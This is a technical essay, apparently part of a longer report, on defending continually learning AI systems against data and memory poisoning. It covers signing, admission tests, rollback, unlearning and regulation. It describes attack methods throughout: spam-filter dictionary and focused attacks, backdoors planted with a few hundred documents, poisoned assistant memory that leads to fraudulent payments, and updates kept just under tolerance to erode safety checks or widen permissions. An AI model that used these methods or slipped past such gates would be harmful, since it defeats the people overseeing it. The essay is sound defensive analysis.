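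SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) concludes that a signed file is "not necessarily a trustworthy one". The records correctly named the project and its release process, but the attackers had compromised that process. SLSA's third level requires the build platform to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing signing credentials. The SLSA project argues that meeting these requirements would have blocked the attackers' route.

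Isolating the build system helps less when the malicious code is already in the source. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that in June 2026 attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to add malicious code to several projects without review. At least 32 packages then went out with valid provenance. The build system could have worked perfectly and still produced malware from that code.

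SLSA also recommends independent rebuilding, in which a second party builds the software from the same source on separate machines and compares the results. If the build is reproducible, this could expose a SolarWinds-style attack, since the attacker would not have swapped the file on the second party's machines. It would not expose malicious code in the source itself.

Poisoned training data resembles the Red Hat case. It enters through the intended route, and the training code then works correctly. Even if a second company could repeat the training exactly on the same data, it would get the same poisoned model.

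### Signing model files

In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, developed with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). That June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) described the library's format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. OMS lists the hash of every file and signs the whole list, so an attacker can't combine genuine weights with altered settings. Users recalculate the hashes and compare them with the list.

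CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim describes the data and process that produced the model, and a property claim might give its score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim, and the user has to decide whether to believe the signer. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

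All three claims could be true of a model with a backdoor. The hash would match, the model could do well on ordinary tests, and the provenance claim could correctly name a web dataset even though no one had noticed the 250 poisoned documents in it. If someone later discovered that the dataset was bad, they could still use the record to find the models trained on it.

Signatures are most widely used for simple integrity claims. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, including a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so its signature does not show how Meta trained the Llama model.

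OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (July 2025) described automatic signing on Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, as a prototype and an experiment. Maruseac and colleagues listed signed records of training data as future work, and Maruseac (2025) presented a search for every model trained on a poisoned dataset as part of a longer-term vision.

### Checking what a machine is running

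A signature on a file does not show which file a machine has loaded, but hardware attestation can. A protected chip records hashes of the software as it loads, then signs them together with a random number that the checker has just sent. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old answer. The checker then compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

The reports from Uptane's control units serve a similar purpose. Each contains the hash of the installed software and a value that changes with each report. However, an attacker who fully controlled a unit and its key could make it sign a false report. Attestation hardware reduces this risk by keeping the key where the main software cannot access it.

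Attestation checks a component's hash against a list of approved versions, so it works well for parts of a system that stay fixed, such as an email assistant's frozen weights or its payment safeguard. It works poorly for learned state such as the assistant's memory, because the hash changes whenever the assistant stores a note, and no one can list the new hash in advance.

### What a device's own signature adds

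The vendor cannot practically approve every possible memory beforehand, because just 30 notes, each present or absent, give more than a billion combinations. CoSAI says a producer needs to sign a model again after retraining or fine-tuning it, and leaves signing for federated learning and for models on users' devices to future research.

A device can instead sign its own learned state. Suppose the email assistant signs the note saying that Supplier B's invoices are pre-approved. The signature proves that this assistant wrote the note and that nobody has edited it since. It does not reveal that the claim came from the supplier's own website, or that the assistant should never have let it influence payments. An attacker with append access doesn't need the signing key, because the assistant itself signs the poisoned note.

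Such signatures do help against an intruder who breaks into the memory database, because any note the intruder adds will lack a valid signature. This works only if the intruder can't use the signing key. A compromised plugin that can make the assistant save and sign entries would get around the protection.

A designer who wants stronger evidence has three main options, which can also work together.

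### Signing the learning code and its limits

The vendor can sign the code that runs the update loop, along with limits on what the loop may change. A protected part of the device then rejects any change outside those limits. For the email assistant, the limits could let a note affect where an invoice goes but not whether a payment needs confirmation.

In Kloft and Laskov's test of a web-traffic detector, the exploits lay at least 0.06 radii outside the accepted region. If the vendor had limited the movement of the region's centre to 0.05 radii from its original position, no amount of poisoned data could have made the detector accept any of them. The limit has to apply to total movement, because an attacker can get around a per-step limit by taking more steps.

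However, the limits would keep the detector from following a genuine change in traffic of more than 0.05 radii until the vendor signed a new starting point. The vendor has to choose the limits before it knows what the system will need to learn, which is even harder for a large model because it is unclear how far the weights can safely move. Rules about actions, such as requiring confirmation for payments, are easier to write and check.

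### Logging each change

The device can also record every change in a log where later edits are detectable. As in PoEM's log, each entry contains a hash computed from both its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so if someone edits an old entry, the hashes no longer match.

An intruder who controls the whole device could edit an entry and recalculate the later hashes. To make such edits detectable, the device has to send its latest hash regularly to someone the intruder doesn't control. If it does so every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being caught. Sigstore, the signing service in the Kaggle experiment, similarly records signing events in a transparency log that outsiders can inspect.

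A log does not stop a bad change. It has to record where each change came from, and the learning system must not be able to tamper with the code that writes it. Otherwise, the log may accurately record "Supplier B: invoices pre-approved" but omit the website where the claim appeared.

Notes take up little space, but they can contain private information. The device could log only their hashes, but an investigator would then have to get the notes elsewhere to see what had changed. Weights can also contain private information, though less obviously, and they take up much more space. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes, so a system that updated every five hours and saved a copy each time would store about 67 gigabytes a day.

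### Sending changes back to the vendor

In the third option, the device sends each proposed change to the vendor and uses it only after the vendor signs it. The signed quarantine for skills is one version of this. Uptane is a partial precedent, since its *Best Practices* says that software customised for one device would generally come from the Director repository.

Unlike a single device, the vendor can compare changes across customers. If hundreds of assistants propose the same note about Supplier B in one week, an employee can investigate. But the vendor also sees what its customers' assistants have learned, which may be unacceptable for private email and removes much of the reason for federated learning. Devices can't adopt new changes while they are offline, and an attacker who compromises the vendor can reach all of them at once.

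If 100,000 assistants each proposed five changes a day and each human review took a minute, the vendor would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. It would need fewer if they reviewed only new skills and changes to weights, which are rarer and potentially more harmful, and it relied on signed limits and a log for ordinary notes. If the vendor automated the review instead, it would need an online signing key, and its signature would mean only that the change had passed an automatic test.

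## Testing a change before it takes effect

An automatic reviewer's signature is only as reliable as the test behind it. That test is an admission gate, which a proposed change must pass before the system commits it. The gate must establish that the change is useful and that the system is permitted to make it.

Suppose the email assistant proposes to stop asking for confirmation before it pays the printing firm. The owner confirmed all of the last 200 invoices, so the change would have saved her 200 interruptions without causing a wrong payment. But she wants the confirmation to guard against a fraud that hasn't happened yet, and 200 legitimate invoices are weak evidence that it won't. Even if 1.5% of invoices were fraudulent, a run of 200 legitimate ones would occur about one time in 20.

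Chen and colleagues argue that a change's usefulness is not enough to authorize it, a principle they call "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". If a trial leaves out the relevant counterexamples, the system may keep a change that is unsafe elsewhere. Someone entitled to give permission, here the owner, has to approve the change. In their model, the system may also revise or quarantine a change instead of accepting or refusing it.

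### A spam filter that learned to reject real mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed what can happen when a retrained filter takes effect without being tested first. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, in an organisation that regularly retrains it on everyone's mail. The attacker could only send messages, and the filter was trained on all of them as spam.

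SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

score(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages in the training mail that contain w, and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The filter smooths these scores, then classifies a message using at most 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from the neutral 0.5.

In the dictionary attack, each message contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. If a filter trained on 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages is then trained on 101 attack messages, the spam score of a common word that appeared in 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The score of a rare word that appeared in ten legitimate messages and one spam message rises from 0.09 to 0.91. Legitimate mail contains many rare words, such as product names, which the filter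 now treats as strong signs of spam.

The most effective practical version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would then gain nothing from the filter. But the 1% figure understates the attacker's effort, because the messages were enormous. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail. A limit on message length would have caught this version, although an attacker could adapt to it.

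A focused attack tries to make a spam filter misclassify a specific message that the attacker expects the victim to receive. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer might send the customer spam containing the rival's name, products and employees. In one experiment, the attacker sent 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000 messages and guessed 30% of the words in each target message. This changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

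### Measuring each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), is an early admission gate. For each new message, it works as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
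4. Repeat this five times with fresh samples, and reject the new message if the average harm is too large.

The training sets are tiny so that one message makes a visible difference. In the tests, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by an average of at least 6.8 out of about 25. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these two values rejected every dictionary message and none of the 120 ordinary ones.

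RONI could not tell focused attacks from ordinary spam. The damage falls on a message that has not arrived yet, so the 50 test messages may show nothing. The design has other gaps too:

- An attacker could spread the dictionary over more messages, so that each does less harm than the threshold allows.
- RONI tests messages one at a time. It would miss data that does harm only in combination, and a test before learning also misses delayed backdoors.
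- The test messages come from the same pool as the training mail. If the attacker was already sending mail when the organisation collected that pool, the yardstick itself contains poison.

The method also requires ten training runs per message. These runs take little compute for a word-counting filter but are impractical for a large language model, so its developers have to test whole batches instead.

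Nelson and colleagues also tried letting the filter learn from bad messages and then resetting its cut-offs between "legitimate", "unsure" and "spam". This kept the filter from calling any legitimate message spam, but it also blocked very little, because nearly all real spam ended up as "unsure" even when the attack made up only 1% of the inbox.

### A test set that contributors cannot reach

A trusted test set closes the last gap in the list, because contributors cannot influence its cases. For the email assistant, the vendor's staff could write the cases themselves or take them from mail whose history they had checked. The vendor must also keep the cases out of the training data.

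A trusted set can even help against focused attacks, but only if the defender knows beforehand what needs protecting. For example, a company that expects bids from six suppliers can put a sample bid from each into the trusted set and reject any update that would send one of them to the spam folder.

Tests of how well an update does its job need a different pass mark from tests of whether it stays within its permissions. It makes sense to average over filing decisions, since an update that files 97% of invoices correctly instead of 95% is an improvement even if it gets a few new ones wrong. But an update that makes even one payment without confirmation should fail, however accurately it files invoices.

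Small test sets give less assurance than they seem to. If an assistant handles 90% of 500 representative cases correctly, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a real loss of one or two points is hard to distinguish from chance. Rare failures are even harder to detect, since an assistant that passes all 300 payment tests could still fail in one of every hundred cases.

A gate also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing and the attacker can try 20 different ones, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the attempts are independent. A system with a five-hour cycle runs its tests about 1,750 times a year, and each time it keeps versions that happen to do well on those particular cases. The vendor can reduce this problem by regularly replacing cases and keeping a second set only for occasional audits.

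### Trying the new version on real work

A new version can also run alongside the old one before it takes over. Both versions of the email assistant read the same incoming mail, but only the old one acts. The new one records what it would have done, and someone examines the cases where the two disagree. This tests the new version on mail that no test author thought of, and if it chooses to make a mistaken payment, the payment is logged but not sent.

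The method needs almost twice the computing power, and the new version must not write to the memory that the old one uses. The method also can't show what would have happened after the new version acted. If the new version would have asked a supplier a question, nobody learns how the supplier would have answered or what the new version would have done with the reply.

A limited release fills this gap by letting the new version act for a small group of users first. This is common practice in AI. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes how providers randomly route some users to an updated model and compare the results, or give selected organisations a private preview. CERRE is a think tank, and the paper was prepared with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

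Testing a change on a small group of users limits the damage it can do, but the trial may miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000 each day, a one-day trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of missing it. After release to 100,000 users, the same fault would harm about ten a day. If the group is made up of volunteers, an attacker can sign up with many accounts and praise a poisoned version. Selecting users at random keeps the attacker's share of the group about the same as in the whole population.

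The trial must also last long enough for users to notice a fault. Cursor tests each version of Composer before release, and Jackson and colleagues report that the company receives feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback will then arrive more slowly, so a trial that fits into a five-hour cycle will collect less of it.

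Testing an updated system on its own can miss problems that the update causes in other systems. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, a second uses that rating to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the risk-rating system recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update passes its own tests, but "high risk" now refers to a different group of patients, so the alarm system may perform worse even though it has not changed. To catch this, the hospital would need to run all the connected systems together on the same test patients.

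### Fifty small losses

Many gates compare a new version with the one before it and allow a small drop in score, because scores vary by chance and a useful update may slightly reduce performance elsewhere. If each update may lose 2% of the previous version's safety score, the score after n updates can fall to 0.98ⁿ of the original. That is about 82% after ten updates and 36% after 50. At one update every five hours, 50 updates take less than 11 days.

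Lin and colleagues describe the same danger in systems that rewrite their own workflow. Each generation may weaken a safety module by an amount within the tolerance, so an audit that compares neighbouring versions finds nothing, even though a comparison across ten generations may show that no recognisable safety mechanism is left. They argue that this could happen but do not measure how often it does. The weakening can occur without an attacker, but an attacker who knows the tolerance can keep each change just below it.

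The remedy is to compare every version with a fixed baseline. If no version may score below 95% of the original's score, two successive losses of 2% pass and the third fails. A fixed baseline also makes accumulated losses easier to detect. In a 500-case test, a fall from 90% to 88.2% can be hard to distinguish from chance, but ten such losses bring the score down to about 74%, which is too large a fall to attribute to chance.

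Permissions can expand in the same way. An assistant allowed to read invoices gains access to the address book, then the calendar, then the payment history, and each step looks minor. Lin and colleagues warn that such expansions can pass any check that evaluates one step at a time. The gate should therefore compare the whole current list of permissions with a fixed baseline, the list the owner originally approved.

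However, a baseline cannot stay fixed forever. If the printing firm really changes its bank, a test that expects the old account number will fail every correct version. Updating the baseline automatically would bring the erosion back, though more slowly. If the tolerance is 5% and the current version becomes the new baseline every month, the score could fall to as low as 54% of its original value in a year.

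People who revise the baseline should therefore state a reason and confirm it without relying on the system's own data, for example by phoning the firm. They should correct the affected cases and leave the required score alone, because a change of bank account doesn't justify accepting more mistakes. They should also keep the old baselines so that a later auditor can see whether a series of individually sensible revisions has made the test easier to pass.

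### The case for freezing

A company can avoid much of this trouble by freezing the system between reviewed releases. The strongest reason to do so is that test results remain valid. A safety certificate covers only the state that the tester examined, as Lin and colleagues also stress, and a frozen system stays in that state.

Freezing the deployed system also gives defenders a known good copy to compare it against again. Signatures and hardware attestation work again, because any difference from the approved version is suspicious. If something goes wrong, investigators can reproduce the failure on the same version instead of guessing what the system had learned by then. A backdoor that needs further learning to activate stays inactive in the field, provided the freeze covers memory as well as weights.

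An attacker with append access can then only add data that someone will examine later. Weeks may pass before the next release, so the company has time to notice 500 new accounts praising the same supplier, and victims have time to complain. Reviewers can concentrate on four releases a year instead of 1,750.

A company that freezes its system can still collect corrections, train a candidate on them and release the result the next month. Customers get the improvements later, but for many products a month's delay matters little. Invoices, for example, look much the same from one month to the next. Anyone who wants a system to learn continuously should have to show the benefit of learning faster.

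### When the delay is expensive

In some settings, training only on recent data helps a lot. In Wang and Feizi's tests on world news, a model trained on the latest month of data did far better than one trained on the whole past year.

Attackers change their methods too, and a frozen defence cannot adapt to them. A spammer who finds a wording that gets past a filter on the second day of a three-month freeze can use it for the remaining 88 days. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the filter would be retrained periodically, for example every week, because both spam and legitimate mail change. Without retraining, their attack could not have worked, but ordinary spammers would have evaded the filter more easily.

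A freeze preserves faults along with good behaviour, so the company needs an emergency route for urgent fixes. An attacker may try to use that route because it involves less review. Long gaps between updates also put more changes into each release. If a quarterly update combines 13 weeks of data and turns out to be worse, finding the week that caused the problem takes more work than it would with weekly updates. A freeze also does not remove poisoned data by itself, and a backdoor planted with a few hundred poisoned documents can pass a slow review as easily as a fast one if the reviewers don't know the trigger.

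For most assistants, it seems better to freeze the weights, permissions and scoring rule than to let them change. Facts and minor preferences should still update quickly, because an owner who has to wait a month for her assistant to learn which folder she uses will stop correcting it.

### How much time there is for review

Batch retraining, gated learning and free learning differ mainly in how long a change waits before it takes effect, and that wait determines which checks are possible.

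| Way of learning | Time for review | Checks that fit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch retraining | Weeks or months | Human review, long simulated use, outside testers, staged release | A medical scanner's software with a new version each quarter |
| Gated learning | Minutes to days | Automatic tests, a short parallel run, one person's approval | Composer's five-hour cycle, or OpenClaw's approval queue |
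| Free learning | None | Limits set in advance, and monitoring afterwards | An assistant that uses a new note on the next email |

The first row allows enough time to run the long simulated histories that can expose a delayed backdoor, but Composer's cycle does not. Faster computers also cannot shorten the wait for a user to notice a fault or for a supplier to respond.

One product can use all three. The email assistant's vendor might retrain its weights twice a year, test each new skill for a day before enabling it, and let notes about filing take effect at once. The sensible waiting time depends on how much harm a bad change could do before someone noticed, compared with the drawbacks of delay.

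### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest technical requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. The email assistant and Composer would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission online edition) requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such feedback loops as one cause of shifting data, along with ordinary events such as a hospital buying a new X-ray machine. Article 15 also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to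 the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components.

The article sets no numbers and prescribes no particular test. It refers to manipulating "the training data set", which fits retraining better than a false note in an agent's memory. Its general duty to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities might cover memory poisoning, which the text does not mention.

*Article 43*, also in the Commission's edition, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a learning system do not count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have examined those changes. In effect, the provider gets permission for a range of future changes instead of for each one.

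The Act does not settle how wide that range may be. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define their first assessment. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. CERRE gives the example of a hiring tool that an employer retrains on the latest 12 months of applications, after which its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. It is unclear whether that is routine maintenance or a substantial modification. A poisoned update that stayed inside the declared range would apparently not trigger a new assessment, although the duties in Article 15 would still apply.

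Draft guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets out more practical questions about an update: whether it opens new routes for attack, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. CERRE suggests that guidance on the AI Act could use the same method. The questions would also suit the permission side of an admission gate.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set their starting dates at 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety laws. It cites late technical standards as one reason for the extra burden on companies. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, and the regulation does not explain whether months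 of learning could count as such a change. The regulation also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if the system satisfies certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act. It is not yet clear how closely poisoning will be examined under that route.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of advance permission. Its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a manufacturer's plan contain three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each.

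A plan for software that finds tumours in scans might list quarterly retraining on scans from the same type of machine as a permitted modification. Its validation method might require each version to find at least 95% of the tumours in a locked test set. A version that found 99% but also began to recommend treatments would fall outside the plan, because recommending treatments is not a listed modification.

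Some changes still require a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A manufacturer therefore has to foresee what its device will need to learn, which is easier for a tumour detector than for a system that answers open questions. A plan's strength also depends on its validation data. If the same hospitals supply the training and test scans, a poisoned delivery could affect both.

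An international forum of device regulators has also issued guidance on such plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. How to regulate generative AI is less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess devices that use generative AI before release and monitor them afterwards. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, as RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI*.

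### Updates to vehicles

Vehicle makers are already bound by UN Regulations 155 and 156, which entered into force in January 2021. The EU has applied them to all new cars since July 2024.

Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a manufacturer to have a certified management system for assessing risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and for detecting and responding to attacks. Regulation 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to track the software versions in each vehicle type, protect updates against tampering, and determine before release whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need further approval. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

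These rules fit a manufacturer that collects data from its cars, retrains a model centrally and sends out the result, but they fit less well if each car learns by itself. Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, and a car that adjusts its own braking model after a winter of icy roads receives no package. The manufacturer could hardly assess thousands of different cars every day. It would probably have to set limits on what a car may learn and have the authorities examine those limits, much as the FDA examines a change plan.

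## Undoing what was learned from an attacker

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved version of its learned state. Operators often discover poisoning weeks late, when the system has already learned a great deal on top of it, so rollback discards legitimate learning along with what came from the attacker. A car whose over-the-air update fails can return to its earlier version without this loss, because the failure shows at once and nothing depends on the new software yet.

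### Stopping a payment does not repair the assistant

Suppose the email assistant still has the note "Supplier B: two-day delivery, invoices pre-approved", and a safeguard stops it from paying a fraudulent invoice. Chen and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that people often describe alike:

- Blocking the act. The money stays in the account, but the note stays in memory.
- Removing the poisoned item. Someone deletes the note.
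- Repairing the descendants, meaning the learned state derived from the note. These might include a monthly summary of suppliers, an invoice skill that skips confirmation, and a copy in a colleague's assistant.

A safeguard could block every fraudulent payment without removing any of the notes that led to them.

The defender has to find every descendant, because the attacker needs only one to survive. If there are five and a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it finds all five only 59% of the time. A week without incidents afterwards is weak evidence that the search found them all, because a surviving skill may do nothing until Supplier B sends its next invoice.

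### Poison from day 10, found on day 40

Suppose the assistant read Supplier B's page on day 10, wrote the summary on day 15 and the skill on day 20, and shared the note with the colleague's assistant on day 25. The owner notices a wrong payment on day 40. She has three main options.

| Option | What she loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the copy from day 9 | Everything the assistant has learned since, including her own corrections | The colleague's copy, and the web page, which the assistant may read again |
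| Delete the note only | The delivery time | The summary, the skill and the colleague's copy |
| Restore day 9 and replay the later learning without the page | Computing time, and any learning that the records cannot reproduce | The colleague's copy, and any poison that nobody has identified |

None of these gets the money back. Restoring the copy from day 9 also assumes that the attack began on day 10. If the assistant had read another poisoned page on day 6, the restored copy would still contain what it learned from that page.

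Replay can reintroduce the attacker's influence because the later records come from a poisoned assistant. If the assistant paid Supplier B without asking on day 22 and the owner didn't object, the replay may treat her silence as approval. The operator therefore has to leave out or recompute every session that the note influenced, but nobody can know how the owner would have reacted to a clean assistant.

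For this assistant, a sensible course is to suspend automatic payments, restore its day 9 state and replay only low-risk lessons, such as corrections to its filing. The owner can teach it the rest again.

### Retraining from a clean copy

Deleting a poisoned example from the training data does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that each update to the weights depends on all the updates before it. If the model is updated every five hours, a batch from day 10 would have 144 later versions built on it by day 40. The most dependable remedy is to restore the weights from before the batch and retrain on the later data without the poison. If the poison was in the pretraining text, this means repeating pretraining, the most expensive part of training.

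Bourtoule and colleagues propose SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which needs less computation but which engineers have to set up in advance. Like Levine and Feizi's voting defence, it trains separate models on separate portions of the data, here called shards. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the engineers save the model's weights before adding each slice. To delete an item, they restore the weights saved before its slice and retrain only that model from there.

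With 20 shards of 50 slices each, deleting eight items from a dataset of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, and deleting 18 from a dataset of photographed house numbers was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, deleting 39 items was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss to about two points.

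These gains shrink when the poisoned items are scattered across shards. Eight randomly placed items affect about seven of the 20 shards on average, and 250 would almost certainly affect all of them. Assigning data to shards by account and ordering the slices by date would keep an attacker's data together. The voting defence could also assign data by account. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy and did not test it on poisoning. They require the resulting model to be statistically the same as if it had never seen the item, which is stricter than undoing the damage.

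### Tracing a bad output to the data behind it

Retraining helps only if someone knows which data to remove. Influence functions offer a way to work backwards from a bad output. They estimate how the model's error would change if one of its n training items had been missing:

change in error ≈ (1/n) g_out · H⁻¹ g_item

To trace a bad output, the investigator calculates the model's error as if that output were the correct answer. The influence of a training item on the output is then estimated as g_outᵀ H⁻¹ g_item, where g_out is the gradient of that error, g_item is the gradient of the error on the training item, and H describes how the overall training error curves as the weights change. A large positive result means that removing the item would make the bad output less likely, so the item is worth examining.

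H contains p² numbers for a model with p weights, so engineers have to approximate it. Bourtoule and colleagues doubted that the technique carried over well to deep networks. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find poisoned training data so that engineers can remove its effects from the model.

The investigator also needs a bad output to start from, and a backdoor produces none until someone uses the trigger. Another limitation is that the formula estimates the effect of removing one item at a time. If 250 documents teach the same behaviour, removing any one may change almost nothing, so each can look unimportant.

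### Why unlearning often leaves the poison behind

Approximate unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen data by adjusting a trained model without fully retraining it. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods under generous conditions. They supplied each method with the exact set of poisoned training items and allowed it up to 10% of the computing used for the original training.

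One attack aimed to make an image classifier worse in general. With 1,250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 69.62% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% |
| Further training on the clean data | 86.69% |
| SCRUB, which trains a new "student" model from the old one | 84.15% |
| Retraining only the last layers | 43.26% |
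| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poisoned items | 10% (guessing) |

Further training on clean data worked almost as well as full retraining here, but it typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. Gradient ascent helped against targeted poisoning of the image classifier, although it had destroyed the classifier in the other test. It brought no similar improvement on the language model GPT-2. The paper's title is therefore a little too sweeping, because some methods worked against some attacks, though none worked reliably across them. The models were small by current standards.

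The usual check for successful unlearning asks whether an outsider can still tell that the model trained on a given item. Most methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues built a more sensitive check by adding faint random noise ξ to some training images and later measuring how strongly the model's gradient g for each original image still lined up with that noise:

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

Here ε is the size of the noise. If the model has no trace of the noise, the average of I over many images is zero. This check found traces that the usual check had missed.

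The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures, which they examined in simple linear models. First, poison moves the weights further than ordinary data does, so a small computing budget may not be enough to move them back. Second, it moves them in a direction that clean data hardly affects. This fits the formula for persistent backdoors, in which honest training leaves a backdoor unchanged if the two gradients are at right angles. In that case, more clean training would not help much, and the method would have to use the poisoned examples themselves.

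Later studies have mostly refined this finding. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the defender knew which data were poisoned, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method could no longer preserve accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that even when the unlearned data were clean, models still recognised slightly altered versions of the deleted items more often than retrained models did.

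*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a different method for cases where the training data is no longer available. The method uses a small set of corrupted examples, which need not come from the original data, to estimate the direction in which the corruption moved the network's weights, then moves them back. It helped less with networks trained from random weights than with pretrained ones.

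The defender rarely identifies all the poisoned data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get much worse when the defender has identified less than 80% of it. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that full retraining is no longer a safe standard either, because the unidentified items teach the new model the same backdoor. Their method starts from a known subset of the poisoned data, and its unlearning lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

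The effect of missing some poisoned items depends on how many are left. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough. Removing 80% of 250 documents would leave 50, so retraining would probably remove the backdoor. Removing 80% of 1,500 would leave 300, which could plant it again.

### Following a memory into summaries, skills and copies

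Memory is easier to repair than weights because the system can record which entries it used to write each new one. The descendants of a poisoned item are then everything these records show was derived from it, directly or through other entries, including search indexes and saved answers.

Existing memory products do this badly. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six and found that between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained available to the agent after a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete. Reversing the usual clean-up order, their system withdraws every entry derived from the source at once, then tries to rebuild each one from sources that are still valid. A rebuilt entry returns to use only if it passes a check and everything it depends on has been repaired.

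Rebuilding takes work, so MemoRepair selects the entries that maximise

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if it rebuilds entry i and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the entry's value, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how much cost matters. It may select an entry only if it also selects the entries needed to rebuild it.

This reduced exposure to 0%, which the design guarantees if the records of what influenced what are complete. After deletions, however, MemoRepair restored only 22.4% of the entries it had considered repairable on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. Trying to rebuild everything raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%, so most entries had too little valid material left. These tests concerned outdated information, not an attacker who tries to hide these influences.

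After an attack, it seems safer to withdraw all descendants of the attacker's content and restore the harmless ones after review. This can withdraw more than necessary, because a summary that draws on Supplier B's page may still be correct about the other suppliers. When no attacker is involved, a more selective repair looks promising. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found that a repair could correct 97% to 100% of the wrong memories while leaving 44% to 45% of all descendants alone.

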